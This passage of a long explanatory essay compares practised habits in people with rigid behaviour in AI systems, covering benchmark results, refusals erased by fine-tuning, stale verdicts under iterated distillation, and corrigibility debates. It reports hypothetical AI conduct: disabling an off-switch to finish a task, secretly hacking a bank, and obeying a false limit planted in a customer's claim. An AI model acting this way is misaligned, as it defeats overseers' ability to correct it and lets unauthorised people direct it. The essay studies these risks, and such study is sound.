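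In this maze, replacing the chosen action with a random one 20% of the time kept PPO agents sensitive to the signal. This did not work in another task, where the agent fetched a key from the start of a corridor and took it to a door at the end. In training the agent always began beside the key, so it already had the key by the time it neared the door. When the researchers started it near the door without the key, it had not learned to go back for it.

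This rise and fall is a fairly close counterpart to overtraining, and the explanation resembles Perez and Dickinson's account of rats that settle into a steady rhythm. But the ice changed the agent's route and left the value of both goals unchanged. When the researchers examined the trained networks, they also found that the policy did not use variables it needed, so the signal no longer affected its choices, whereas Coutureau and Killcross's rats still knew what the lever brought. The mazes are also tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far this happens in realistic settings, although they cite earlier reports of agents in more complex games that came to rely on timers or on their own past actions.

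### Answers that move from the context into the weights

A similar decline can occur in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer can answer a question from its weights or from examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a network has to name unfamiliar symbols. Each symbol always has the same name, and the context always includes the symbol next to its name, so the network can either copy the name or remember it. If the context then shows new names for the symbols, a network that copies will use them, while one that remembers will use the old names.

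Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data for which the networks could get correct answers either from the context or from information stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, but with further training it disappeared and the networks came to rely on their weights instead. The training error fell throughout, so it would not have revealed the change. The researchers saw this across a range of network sizes and datasets and concluded that in-context learning is often temporary. They ask how far people should overtrain transformers to get compact models that are cheap to run.

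Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a simplified model in which a gate switches between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses the weights. They identified which properties of the training data make in-context learning emerge and later disappear, and found that a full transformer trained on the same simplified data behaved in line with the theory. They also produced both context-based and weight-based behaviour in a large language model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on various collections of prompts. The gate's role is similar to that of the rule that divides control in Daw's theory.

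In one respect, this result is closer to Adams's experiment than any other machine result. The task stays the same, and with more practice the system's answers stop depending on current information. The transformers are therefore better evidence than the refund model that practice itself can matter.

In other respects the match is poor. Adams changed how much the rats valued the food, whereas the context in a naming task supplies a fact. Adams also confirmed that his overtrained rats disliked the pellets, but a network that no longer uses its context may have no comparable internal record of the fact. Artificial data can make memorising answers and using the context equally good strategies throughout training. Ordinary text seldom does, because a language model constantly meets passages whose details it could not have memorised. The risk should be greatest where the context never varies,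 for example if a model reads the same page of instructions for the whole of a long training run.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Famous puzzles appear many times in language models' training data, so researchers can change one condition and see whether a model still solves the famous version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 164 such altered problems, 84 in mathematics and 80 based on ten well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and gave the usual sequence. Another model treated the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem"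 as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

To exclude cases where a model had missed the condition, the researchers had a second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether the first model had understood the condition. They then calculated accuracy among only the answers that passed. A test of habit needs this kind of check, although it relies on the second model's judgment. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for pairs of models with and without long reasoning.

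| Model | Altered puzzles, without reasoning | Altered puzzles, with reasoning | Altered competition maths, without reasoning | Altered competition maths, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 | 58.6 | 50.5 |

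These figures have uncertainties of roughly 3 to 8 points. The difference is large for the Qwen models and close to zero for Gemini on the puzzles. On a second set of altered maths problems, OpenAI's o3-mini (49.6%) did better than ChatGPT-4o (42.9%), which does not reason at length. Reasoning made models more rigid in most of the comparisons, but by very different amounts.

A model that takes in a condition and then solves the familiar problem looks like a person making a capture error. But some of these models had dismissed the condition because they concluded that the user must have made a mistake, and a person might reasonably suspect a misprint too. Jang and colleagues therefore added hints to Qwen3-32B's prompt that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions. Accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%,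 depending on the hint, compared with 75% on the original problems. Suspected misprints therefore explain at most some of the failures, although the altered problems may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the famous version.

Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and making it answer raised its accuracy on the altered problems to 54%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 75% to 31%. In wrong answers, a growing share of the reasoning resembled the original solution as the text went on. By contrast, Hardwick's participants gave the old response when rushed and the new one when they had time. Perhaps the practised behaviour in these models is the long derivation itself, in which case extra time gives them more opportunity to fall back on it.

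Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, offer an explanation that does not involve habit. They tested 15 models on simple instructions, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On 541 such prompts, 13 of the 14 models they compared did worse with reasoning. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. They also measured attention, which determines how strongly a network draws on each earlier word as it writes the next, and found that the models gave less of it to the words of the instruction after reasoning.

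A model has no familiar answer to fall back on when asked to mention AI three times, so a long line of reasoning may instead make it lose track of the instruction. This could also explain some of the failures on altered puzzles, but not those where the model discusses the condition and dismisses it. Reasoning also helped models follow some requests that go against their defaults, such as leaving out the final punctuation mark.

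### Instructions that contradict training conventions

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests such requests. The researchers listed the conventions followed in the examples people write to train language models, then wrote 1,012 questions that call for the opposite. Half are in English and half in Chinese, and they fall into eight categories. Some call for code without comments, others for advice without lists or paragraph breaks, and others for deliberately wrong answers. Language models marked the responses and agreed with human experts on 98% of a validation set.

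On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 75.7%, followed by o3-mini and then GPT-5 with 73.7%. Models that reason at length generally did better than those that don't. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the ordinary version 40.3%. This seems to contradict the puzzle results for the same family of models.

The two tests may measure different kinds of practice. A model that has to leave the comments out of its code can notice the requirement while it reasons, much as a person with enough time can override a practised response. When the practised behaviour is itself a way of reasoning, the model has no separate step in which to notice it. The scores in *Inverse IFEval* only partly fit this idea. Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score for deliberately wrong answers from 21.9% to 58.4%, but cut its score in the question correction category from 34.8% to 5.9%.

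A low score can also have causes other than practice. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72% on writing code without comments and 0% on giving deliberately wrong answers. A model that will not give a wrong answer may be pursuing accuracy, as its developers wanted, and a small model may fail because the task is too hard for it. The benchmark was built without access to data on how often each model had practised each convention.

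### Repetition within a session

People who have solved several problems by a long method often keep using it when a shorter one would do, which psychologists call a mental set. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested for this in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add everything on the left and subtract 3. A model with a mental set should use more steps on the first kind of sum after practising the second kind.

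Correct answers took one step, or three when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, whatever the order of the problems. GPT-4o got two of the six shortcut problems right when they came alone and four when they followed the longer problems, whereas a harmful mental set would have lowered its accuracy. The prompt had asked for steps, but Haq and colleagues take the three-step answers as a sign of mental sets. The study is also too small to rule the effect out, because with six problems in each condition, one answer changes the score by 17 percentage points.

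The fishing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tests persistence with a goal. Players fill a net with one kind of animal and lose its contents if they switch to another. The researchers calculated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0. The average score was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it changed its goal in only 10 of 40 games, and never more than once in a game.

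The same researchers tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model and the newest in any of these studies, on a potion-brewing game in which the player chooses one of six potions each turn and guesses its recipe. GPT-5.4 used the same kind of web page as the human players. It chose the same potion as on the previous turn 84% of the time and guessed the recipe correctly on 27% of turns, compared with 54% and 40% for people. GPT-5, which had played a text version, also repeated its choices, but it stayed with potions it had managed to brew. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat its choices whether or not they had worked.

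A learner that strengthens whatever it has just done, as in Miller's theory, would behave like this. However, the researchers warn that performance on a web page also depends on how well a model sees, and GPT-5.4 may have had trouble with the controls. None of the models was trained between turns in either game, so any effect of repetition had to come through the context. GPT-5.4's repetition began within one session, far sooner than an overtrained rat's.

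### Resisting instructions and yielding to training

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that further training can easily remove practised behaviour from a model, which suggests that practice does not always fix behaviour firmly in the weights. They studied how language models refuse harmful requests. Refusals are often formulaic, and about half of those from one Llama 3 model began with "I cannot provide information".

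Researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed, unrelated sentence, or a reply written for the particular request. The model learned to give both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for requests it had not seen. At the start of training, the refusal and the unrelated sentence produced similarly large adjustments to the network's last layer, while the replies written for each request produced one about an eighth as large.

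Further training on harmless material soon undid such refusals. After safety training on a fixed refusal, Mistral-7B gave harmful replies to 24% of the requests in a standard test, and the further training raised this to 87%. When the safety training had used replies written for each request, the figure rose from 11% to 70%, so replies that depend on the request lasted only a little better.

This is consistent with the evidence of rigidity. An instruction changes the model's input but not its weights, so it can affect the answer only through weights that already respond to it. A training example changes the weights.

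This can have a large effect in the refund model whose score is wx + uL + b, with L entered as the difference from £100. If w is −0.1, b is 10 and u is still zero, the model approves a £75 claim even after the manager lowers the limit to £50, which makes L −50. The engineers then train it on a single £75 claim that she has refused under the new limit. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input, so u now changes too, because L is no longer zero. With a step size of 0.001, this one example moves the cut-off under the new limit from £100 to about £45.

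The same step moves the cut-off under the old limit from £100 to about £59, so if the manager restored the old limit, the model would wrongly refuse the £75 claim. A real network has far more weights and takes smaller steps, but training on new examples can disturb its other behaviour in the same way. The refusals that Zhang and colleagues studied disappeared during training unrelated to harmful requests.

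Adams's overtrained rats showed a similar mix of rigidity and flexibility. They ignored the devaluation in the extinction test but pressed less once the pellets came back, so behaviour that yields to new training can still be a habit. The safety study is evidence against a different idea, that whatever a model has learned becomes entrenched. Even that evidence is limited, because the model learned the sentence in 100 steps and so had little practice with it. The researchers also did not test whether the refusals resisted new instructions, so nobody has shown that a single trained behaviour of a language model can both resist new instructions and yield to new training.

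### Slips, habits and plain errors

With slips and habits defined as before, the results fall out roughly as follows.

| Result | Closest description | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs past the coin (Langosco and colleagues) | Error in what the agent learned | It may be pursuing the end of the level as a goal |
| Maze agent that forgets the signal (Suau and colleagues) | Habit | The route changed, and the value of the goals did not |
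| Loss of in-context learning (Singh and colleagues) | Habit | Artificial data, with no goal to change |
| Familiar solution to an altered puzzle (Jang and colleagues) | Slip in some answers, mistake in others | Amount of practice unknown |
| Simple instruction missed after reasoning (Li and colleagues) | Error | Some missed instructions also go against a default |
| Training convention kept against instructions (*Inverse IFEval*) | Undecided | Ability, aims and practice all affect the score |
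| Persistence in the fishing and potion games | Undecided | No comparison of short and long practice |

The researchers controlled all the training of the small systems that produced the two results most like habits. They did not control the training of the large language models, whose results on altered puzzles most resemble slips. Those results are also the hardest to classify, because a model that takes the alteration for a typing error by the user is acting on a false belief, which makes its answer a mistake in Reason's sense rather than a slip.

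Counting the failures on each question could help to distinguish slips from a settled misreading. Jang and colleagues gave each model each problem 16 times. A model that makes slips should solve the altered problem on some attempts and the familiar one on others, while a model with a settled misreading should fail nearly every time. An average accuracy of 38% is compatible with either, since a model could have solved every puzzle on about six attempts, or solved 38% of the puzzles every time and the rest never.

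## Whether distillation makes a model less responsive to its overseer

The experiments on trained models changed a rule, a cue or a route after training. None of them took a model through several rounds of distillation while its overseer changed her mind. The worry that each round makes a model less responsive to her therefore rests on an argument, which has five premises:

1. Each round trains the model on judgements that the overseer made under the values she held at the time.
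2. Training gives the model her verdicts but not her reasons.
3. After her values change, the model gives stale verdicts until somebody tells it about the change or retrains it.
4. She uses the model's answers to work out her own in the next round, so stale verdicts enter the new training data.
5. The more of her thinking moves into the model, the less the model responds when she changes her mind.

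Each premise has a reply, but several of the replies require the overseer to do work that distillation was supposed to save her.

### Judgements from an earlier time

A judgement the overseer recorded in March can't reflect a value she adopted in June, so the first premise is true of any training on recorded judgements. Engineers can reply that they will retrain the model often, but whether that is practical depends on how many new judgements she has to supply.

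The experiments by Christiano and colleagues give some reason for optimism. The second model, which predicted the overseer's moves, needed only tens of thousands of examples, while a model that learned the same toy tasks directly from correct answers needed tens of millions. If the overseer's values changed, she might therefore have to supply only new examples of her own moves, and the second model could regenerate the rest of the training data from them. But the researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

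Old values can also survive in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues updated it throughout training because the model's answers to the smaller questions kept changing, but their overseer was an algorithm whose rules stayed the same. If a human overseer changed her mind, engineers would have to decide what to do with her old moves. Suppose the predictor trains on 10,000 old moves and 1,000 new ones, all for the same kind of question, and nothing in the records shows which are which. Its best prediction would give her old move a probability of 91%. If the engineers discard the old moves, they also lose the ones that her change of mind did not affect.

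One round of retraining may not be enough either. The model first learned simple answers that the overseer could give alone, then harder ones that she built from those. If an outdated priority affects the simple answers, she has to correct them first, and each later round can correct the next layer. An answer that rests on six layers of simpler ones could take seven rounds to correct.

### Whether the reasons get through

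The way the overseer breaks down a question shows her reasons, but the model is trained only on the question and her final answer. It might still learn her reasons in some other way.

Researchers in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic tested how far the verdicts a model is trained on determine the reasons it learns. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they first trained two models on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses. In one model's documents the reason was affordability, and in the other's it was pro-American values. The researchers then trained both models on the same set of cheese preferences. Each model generalised in line with the value it had read about.

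The verdicts fit either reason, as the second premise implies, but the researchers could supply the reason separately. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models trained this way also kept to their intended values better in situations the training had not covered. In another post on the same blog, Anthropic reports that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that one of the methods that worked best was teaching its model Claude to explain why some actions are better than others.

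So engineers can train a model on reasons as well as verdicts. But these studies gave models a reason and then tested them in new situations, without taking the reason away. To test responsiveness, researchers could tell the first model that affordability no longer matters and see whether its cheese preferences change. Even if a model can explain a verdict, it may have reached it in some other way, much as people in the slips-of-action task could point out the worthless fruit and still press for it.

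### Telling the model about the change

An overseer can change a model's answers without retraining it if its earlier training made it responsive to instructions given at the time of use, as the refund examples showed. She also has to notice that her values have changed and be able to say how. A manager can state a new refund limit in a few words. But an overseer who has gradually come to care more about people in the outer districts may not notice the change until a verdict on a transit design seems wrong to her, and even then she may not know how much journey time she would give up for them.

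Amplification adds another difficulty because the overseer asks many small questions, and each goes to a copy of the model that receives only that question. If she mentions the outer districts when she sets the main task, the copy that estimates a tunnel's usefulness won't receive that information unless somebody repeats it in the question.

Chi Nguyen explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) that the scheme gives each copy of the model very little information, because a short, simple input is less likely to contain something that makes the model misbehave. Attaching a page of new priorities to every question would weaken this protection. The overseer could attach only the part relevant to each question, but then she would have to work out which part that is.

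### Stale answers in the next round

Suppose the overseer asks 20 small questions on the way to one final answer. Each reply is stale with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stale is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Almost two thirds of her final answers would then draw on a verdict she no longer holds, although 95% of the replies were up to date.

The replies are probably not independent, because the copies that answer her all trained on the same old verdicts and are likely to be out of date about the same things. If all 20 replies depended on a single priority that might be outdated, they would all be stale or all be current, and the chance of at least one stale reply would be 5%. If the questions fell into four topics of five, and the replies within each topic were either all stale or all current, the chance would be 19%.

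On average, one reply in 20 is stale in each of these cases, but the overseer's chance of noticing differs. With independent errors, she typically sees one or two stale replies among many good ones, and they may look out of place. When all 20 are stale, they agree with each other, so she sees no contradiction.

A stale reply also does not always affect the overseer's final answer. If each one has a one in five chance of getting past her and making that answer stale, the 64% falls to 18%.

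One way to check the replies is to ask several copies of the model the same question, which Nguyen describes as part of Christiano's plan for making the system more reliable. If each copy independently gives a stale reply 5% of the time, taking the majority answer of three copies reduces that rate to 0.7%, and the chance of at least one stale reply among 20 falls from 64% to 14%. Voting helps much less if the copies tend to give stale replies to the same questions. If all three do so together on 4% of questions, and each does so independently on 1% of the rest, a single copy still gives a stale reply about 5% of the time, but voting only reduces the 64% to 56%.

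Voting can work extremely well when errors are mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a single error in the finished solution. For each move, the researchers sampled several answers, threw out badly formatted ones and let the rest vote. A few moves needed far more rounds of voting than others, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of correlated errors. However, the right move in this puzzle doesn't depend on anybody's values, so a model's view of it can't be out of date.

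An overseer could instead consult different models, hoping they have different faults. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

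Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong, as were models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises, and that harder questions do not explain much of the trend. Both papers studied errors of knowledge and prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about outdated values. Copies distilled from one overseer's verdicts should have even more in common than the models in these studies.

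The overseer herself is a better judge of what is stale, because she holds the current values. To see how careful she has to be, let *c* be the chance that a stale reply gets past her and makes her final answer stale. If a share *p* of the model's answers is stale in one round, the share in the next round is

p′ = 1 − (1 − c × p)²⁰

This is about 20 × *c* × *p* when *p* is small, so the stale share shrinks each round if *c* is below one in 20 and grows if it is above. Starting from 5%, the share falls to 2% and then 0.8% if *c* is 0.02, and rises to 18% and then 52% if *c* is 0.2. These percentages are only illustrative, because the formula again assumes that errors are independent, and also that new training answers completely replace the old ones. But it does show that the fourth premise can be true without staleness building up.

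An overseer can't read 20 replies for each of thousands of final answers, so the predictor would have to do most of the checking. It will catch stale replies only if it was trained on examples of her catching similar ones.

If AlphaGo Zero's network misjudged a position, the program could lose the game, and the loss became part of its training data. Christiano and colleagues point out that their method has no external objective like winning a game, because what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the overseer combines the replies. An outdated verdict on a transit design therefore goes uncorrected until somebody disagrees with it.

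A model's outdated answers might even change the overseer's mind back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. In records of real conversations, the researchers found a lasting fall in the diversity of users' ideas after the release of new GPT versions. Other changes at the time may have contributed to the fall, and most users are not overseers. Still, an overseer who reads the model's old verdicts every day might drift back towards them, and they would match her values again without the model having responded to her.

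### Which thinking the overseer hands over

Whether a model becomes less responsive as more thinking is distilled into it depends on the kind of thinking. At first, the model might answer simple questions about costs and travel times, while the overseer weighs its answers by her current values. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated model could even take over choosing which smaller questions to ask. Once she asks which design is better overall, the model does the weighing, and a change in her priorities no longer affects the result unless the model learns about it.

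The risk therefore comes mainly from delegating value judgements, and less from the number of rounds. An overseer who asked the model only for facts could go through many rounds and still weigh the facts herself, although she would save less time.

One reply to the fifth premise is that the overseer can spend the time she saves on checking verdicts and reconsidering what she wants. If she had to judge every case herself, she might never do either. But reconsidering what she wants can also make her old verdicts out of date. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, includes preferences that change after deployment among the main reasons a developer might want to change an AI's goal, and notes that the AI could change those preferences by doing its job, for instance by helping moral philosophers make progress. An overseer who uses her time well will probably change her mind more often,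 so she will have to instruct or retrain the model more often too.

### A disposition to stay correctable

Christiano has a more general reply that doesn't depend on fixing verdicts one at a time. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its overseer find and correct its mistakes, keeps her informed, helps her clarify her preferences and leaves her in control. He argues that a model with this disposition can tolerate errors in what it has learned about the overseer's values.

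Christiano argues that an agent which pursues a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's values would pass the distortion on to any successor it helped to build. A corrigible agent with the same distorted copy can still predict that she would prefer a more accurate one, so it would help her correct the copy. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because many imperfect starting points lead towards the same good result. He applies the idea to amplification, where values may drift as the overseer combines more copies of the model, but the combined system will keep trying to correct the drift unless it destroys corrigibility itself.

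Nguyen illustrates the kind of goal this requires with a robot painting a wall for an owner who wants it blue. The robot's goal could be to paint the wall blue or to paint it whatever colour she wants. If she changes her mind and asks for green, only a robot with the second goal has a reason to switch. Until it learns of the change, however, it will paint the wall blue too. A correctable model can therefore still give outdated verdicts, but telling it about the change should correct them.

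Wei Dai, who has long taken part in online debates about AI alignment, doubted that a model could acquire this disposition under Christiano's scheme. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he starts with the example of translation. A skilled translator can't write down everything she knows, and she can't use much of that knowledge if she sees only a few words of a sentence at a time. Dai argues that being helpful is similar. A helpful person forms a picture of whoever is asking, works out what they probably mean, and balances the request against their values and their need to stay in control, but she can't fully explain how she does any of this.

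Because the scheme gives the overseer small pieces of work, Dai expected it to produce a model that takes requests too literally and has little independent judgement of what people want. Larger pieces would let the overseer use more of her knowledge, but they might also contain something that corrupts her judgement.

In the discussion that followed, Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, not knowing that its user would think this wrong. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it had kept the hacking secret to stop the user from correcting it. Avoiding that takes much less knowledge than understanding everything the user cares about. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against correction and becomes more competent with amplification.

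Dai concluded that he had misunderstood the term and added a note to his post. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. He granted that even such a core would leave open whether people can avoid value drift as they deliberate.

This narrower definition makes the disposition easier to learn but less useful against stale verdicts, since a model can give any number of them and still count as corrigible. It is more useful against the claim that staleness grows with every round. A model that helps the overseer look for stale verdicts lowers the chance that she misses one, and that chance determines whether staleness grows or shrinks.

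The way the overseer words her questions matters too. Christiano advised asking what to do, given that a set of values is the current best guess about what the user wants, rather than asking which behaviour is best according to those values. His wording leaves room for the answer "check with her first", whereas the other question has an answer even if the values are years old.

Today's language models weaken Dai's objection in one respect, because they learn a great deal about what people want by training on whole passages of ordinary text before any overseer trains them in small pieces. But this earlier training lacks the safeguards that the small pieces were meant to provide, so his dilemma between safety and understanding remains. Dai and Christiano both wanted to see experiments on how people would break such tasks down.

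### Deference as a habit

A model could learn to defer to its overseer in the same way it learns to approve refunds. Suppose training always rewards an assistant for asking the manager before it pays out more than £500. It may have learned that asking lets her prevent expensive errors, or it may only have learned to ask when the sum is large. Now suppose the manager goes on holiday and tells it to use its own judgement. If it keeps sending her questions while customers wait, it is disobeying her instruction by continuing to defer when deferring no longer serves its purpose.

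Deference can also become tied to the wrong cue. If the manager's instructions always arrive in a particular format, a model might learn to obey the format, and then anyone who copies it can give orders. The manager might also mistype a limit as £500 when she means £50. A model that defers out of habit would use the wrong limit, although she would much rather it asked.

Christiano's idea of corrigibility is somewhat like a habit. His essay discusses an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weak, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replied that he expects the principle to influence how the AI reasons, rather than be something the AI considers explicitly. Such a disposition should be harder to argue away than a conclusion the AI has reached by reasoning,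 but it may also be slower to change when circumstances require it.

In an online discussion about whether a corrigible AI would warn its developers when its motives began to shift, one participant compared the shift to a person's change of mind about a habit. He argued that people generally realise at once that they don't endorse a habit, so they have no long period of doubt in which they might ask for help. An AI might likewise stop endorsing deference before it had reported any problem. Another participant replied that people often take a long time to get rid of a habit they no longer endorse, and that religious believers often lose their faith in stages. The first agreed in part, but thought that an AI doing AI research would have more ways to change itself than a person trying to break a habit.

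They were partly talking about different events. Someone's opinion of a habit can change in a moment while their behaviour lags behind. Hardwick's participants, for example, knew the new rule but still pressed the old key when rushed. Similarly, a model that no longer endorsed deference might keep deferring for a while, and its overseer could use that time to discover the change, provided the model still answered honestly.

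The religious example also suggests how deference could go wrong. The second participant thought it would be unhealthy for a believer to take every doubt to a pastor to have it removed, because some of the doubts might be right. Similarly, an overseer who retrained her model each time it reported a disagreement could remove a correct objection.

### When a model should not follow a change

Overseers don't want a model to respond to every change. After an argument with a rude customer, the refund manager might tell the model to refuse all claims for the rest of the day. Thousands of her earlier verdicts may represent her values better than this instruction. Christiano's approach mostly favours what she wants at the moment. On Nguyen's account, the kind of agent Christiano has in mind would not do something its user opposes now, even if she would be glad of it ten years later. That keeps her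 in control, but the agent also goes along with some whims.

Manipulation is harder to deal with, because a manipulated overseer may hold her new values firmly, and the model itself may have manipulated her. Nguyen reports Dai's concern that an AI which tries to clarify people's preferences will also influence those preferences, and that it may be extremely hard to define which influences people would approve of. A model that still gave the old verdicts would be useful here, since the overseer could see what she used to think and ask herself why she had changed her mind. An archived copy would do this just as well, so the model in daily use doesn't have to be unresponsive to her.

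A model should most clearly be insensitive to instructions from people without authority. A customer might write in his refund claim that the limit is now £1,000, and a model that responds to any statement about the limit would pay him. Hudson wants AI systems to accept changes to their goals only through proper channels, which developers can define as broadly or narrowly as they like. The refund model should follow a new limit from the manager and ignore the same sentence in a claim. If limits appear only in the manager's instructions during training, the examples don't teach it the difference, so some claims in the training data should contain false limits.

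An outdated goal is more dangerous than an outdated habit because it can give a model a reason to resist correction. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent receives a payoff for finishing a task and nothing if somebody stops it, but it can disable its off-switch in exchange for a lower total payoff. If finishing is worth 10 and disabling the switch subtracts 1, an agent that expects to be stopped is better off by 9 if it disables the switch. An agent with an outdated goal has a similar incentive to avoid retraining. A refund model that approves £75 claims purely out of habit isn't trying to achieve anything by approving them, so it has no incentive to interfere when engineers retrain it.

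In some cases, people might want a model that they cannot correct. A reader of Christiano's essay asked whether AI systems could trust each other's commitments if their owners could always override them. According to the discussion there, an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties can't be correctable by either of them. A court might be able to correct it, but the parties would have to agree on how to set up the court. Another suggestion there was to treat the agreement and the delegation as separate problems. If people can make a binding commitment in any other way, they can do that first and then hand the work to an AI that remains correctable.

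## Ways to keep practised behaviour responsive to new goals

A refund model cannot follow a new limit if it never reads the limit, and it may ignore a new one if it has only ever read "£100". Engineers have therefore looked for ways to keep the rule where they can change it after training. Most of their experiments involve guard models, which read conversations between users and a chatbot and flag those that break a rule. Like the refund manager, a guard model must judge many cases quickly, under rules that differ from one company to the next.

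### Rules the model reads every time

Many guard models learn a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, instead reads a policy that the user supplies. A gaming forum, for example, can ask it to find posts about cheating.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models for the same job and tested them on rules the models had never practised. They wrote about 500 rules, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. A typical rule is "Do not give discounts". They built the 543 test examples separately, and no rule appears in both the training and test sets.

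In their most useful comparison, copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, received the same amount of training on different material. Before training, the model had an F1 score of 26.7 on the unseen rules. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A copy trained on ordinary safety data, which the researchers had recast as simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content", scored 33.3, while a copy trained on the varied policies scored 75.4. The first copy's training examples also included rules, but so few different ones that it could do well just by learning what harmful content looks like. Like the refund model that always reads £100, it had little need to use the rule.

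Some of the 42-point difference may come from familiarity, since the varied training set also contained the kind of business conversation used in the test. The copy trained on safety data did better on ordinary safety judgements, scoring 79.6 against the other copy's 68.0. A copy trained on a half-and-half mixture, with twice as many examples in the first stage of training, came close to the better copy on each test.

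In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model called BabelGuard on rules from 17 regulatory sources, including the EU AI Act, but held back a tenth of the rules. On cases covered by the held-back rules, the model's average F1 score was 61 without the relevant rule in its input and 75 with it, so the model could make some use of a rule it had not been trained on.

Once the model had trained on the full set of rules, reading the rule mattered less. On the simplest questions, the model scored 97 with the rule and 95 without it. An engineer therefore can't tell from a high score on a familiar rule whether the model is reading the rule or remembering it, which would matter as soon as somebody reversed the rule.

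Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy update. In a second stage of training, they introduced the rules they had held back, along with about five examples for each old rule. Afterwards, the model scored 97 on the simplest questions for both old and new rules, so the update had not damaged what it learned first. But the update only added rules and made none of the old verdicts wrong, so the test could not show whether the model would keep giving outdated verdicts.

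*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of unfamiliar rules. A model reads a conversation and a numbered policy, then must list every rule the conversation breaks. At the first level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, which brings the average to about 29. The third has about 33 rules, written in the invented terms of a fictional framework so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety. The table shows the percentage of lists that were exactly right.

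| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

This measure is strict, because a single error makes the whole list count as wrong and a conversation at the third level breaks about seven rules on average. The researchers also counted missed and wrongly flagged rules as a share of all the rules that either the model or the answer key listed. For GPT-5.5, that share was 10% at the first level and 31% at the third. So a leading model of early 2026 could apply most of a policy it had never seen, but seldom all of it. Developers have since released stronger models, and the benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

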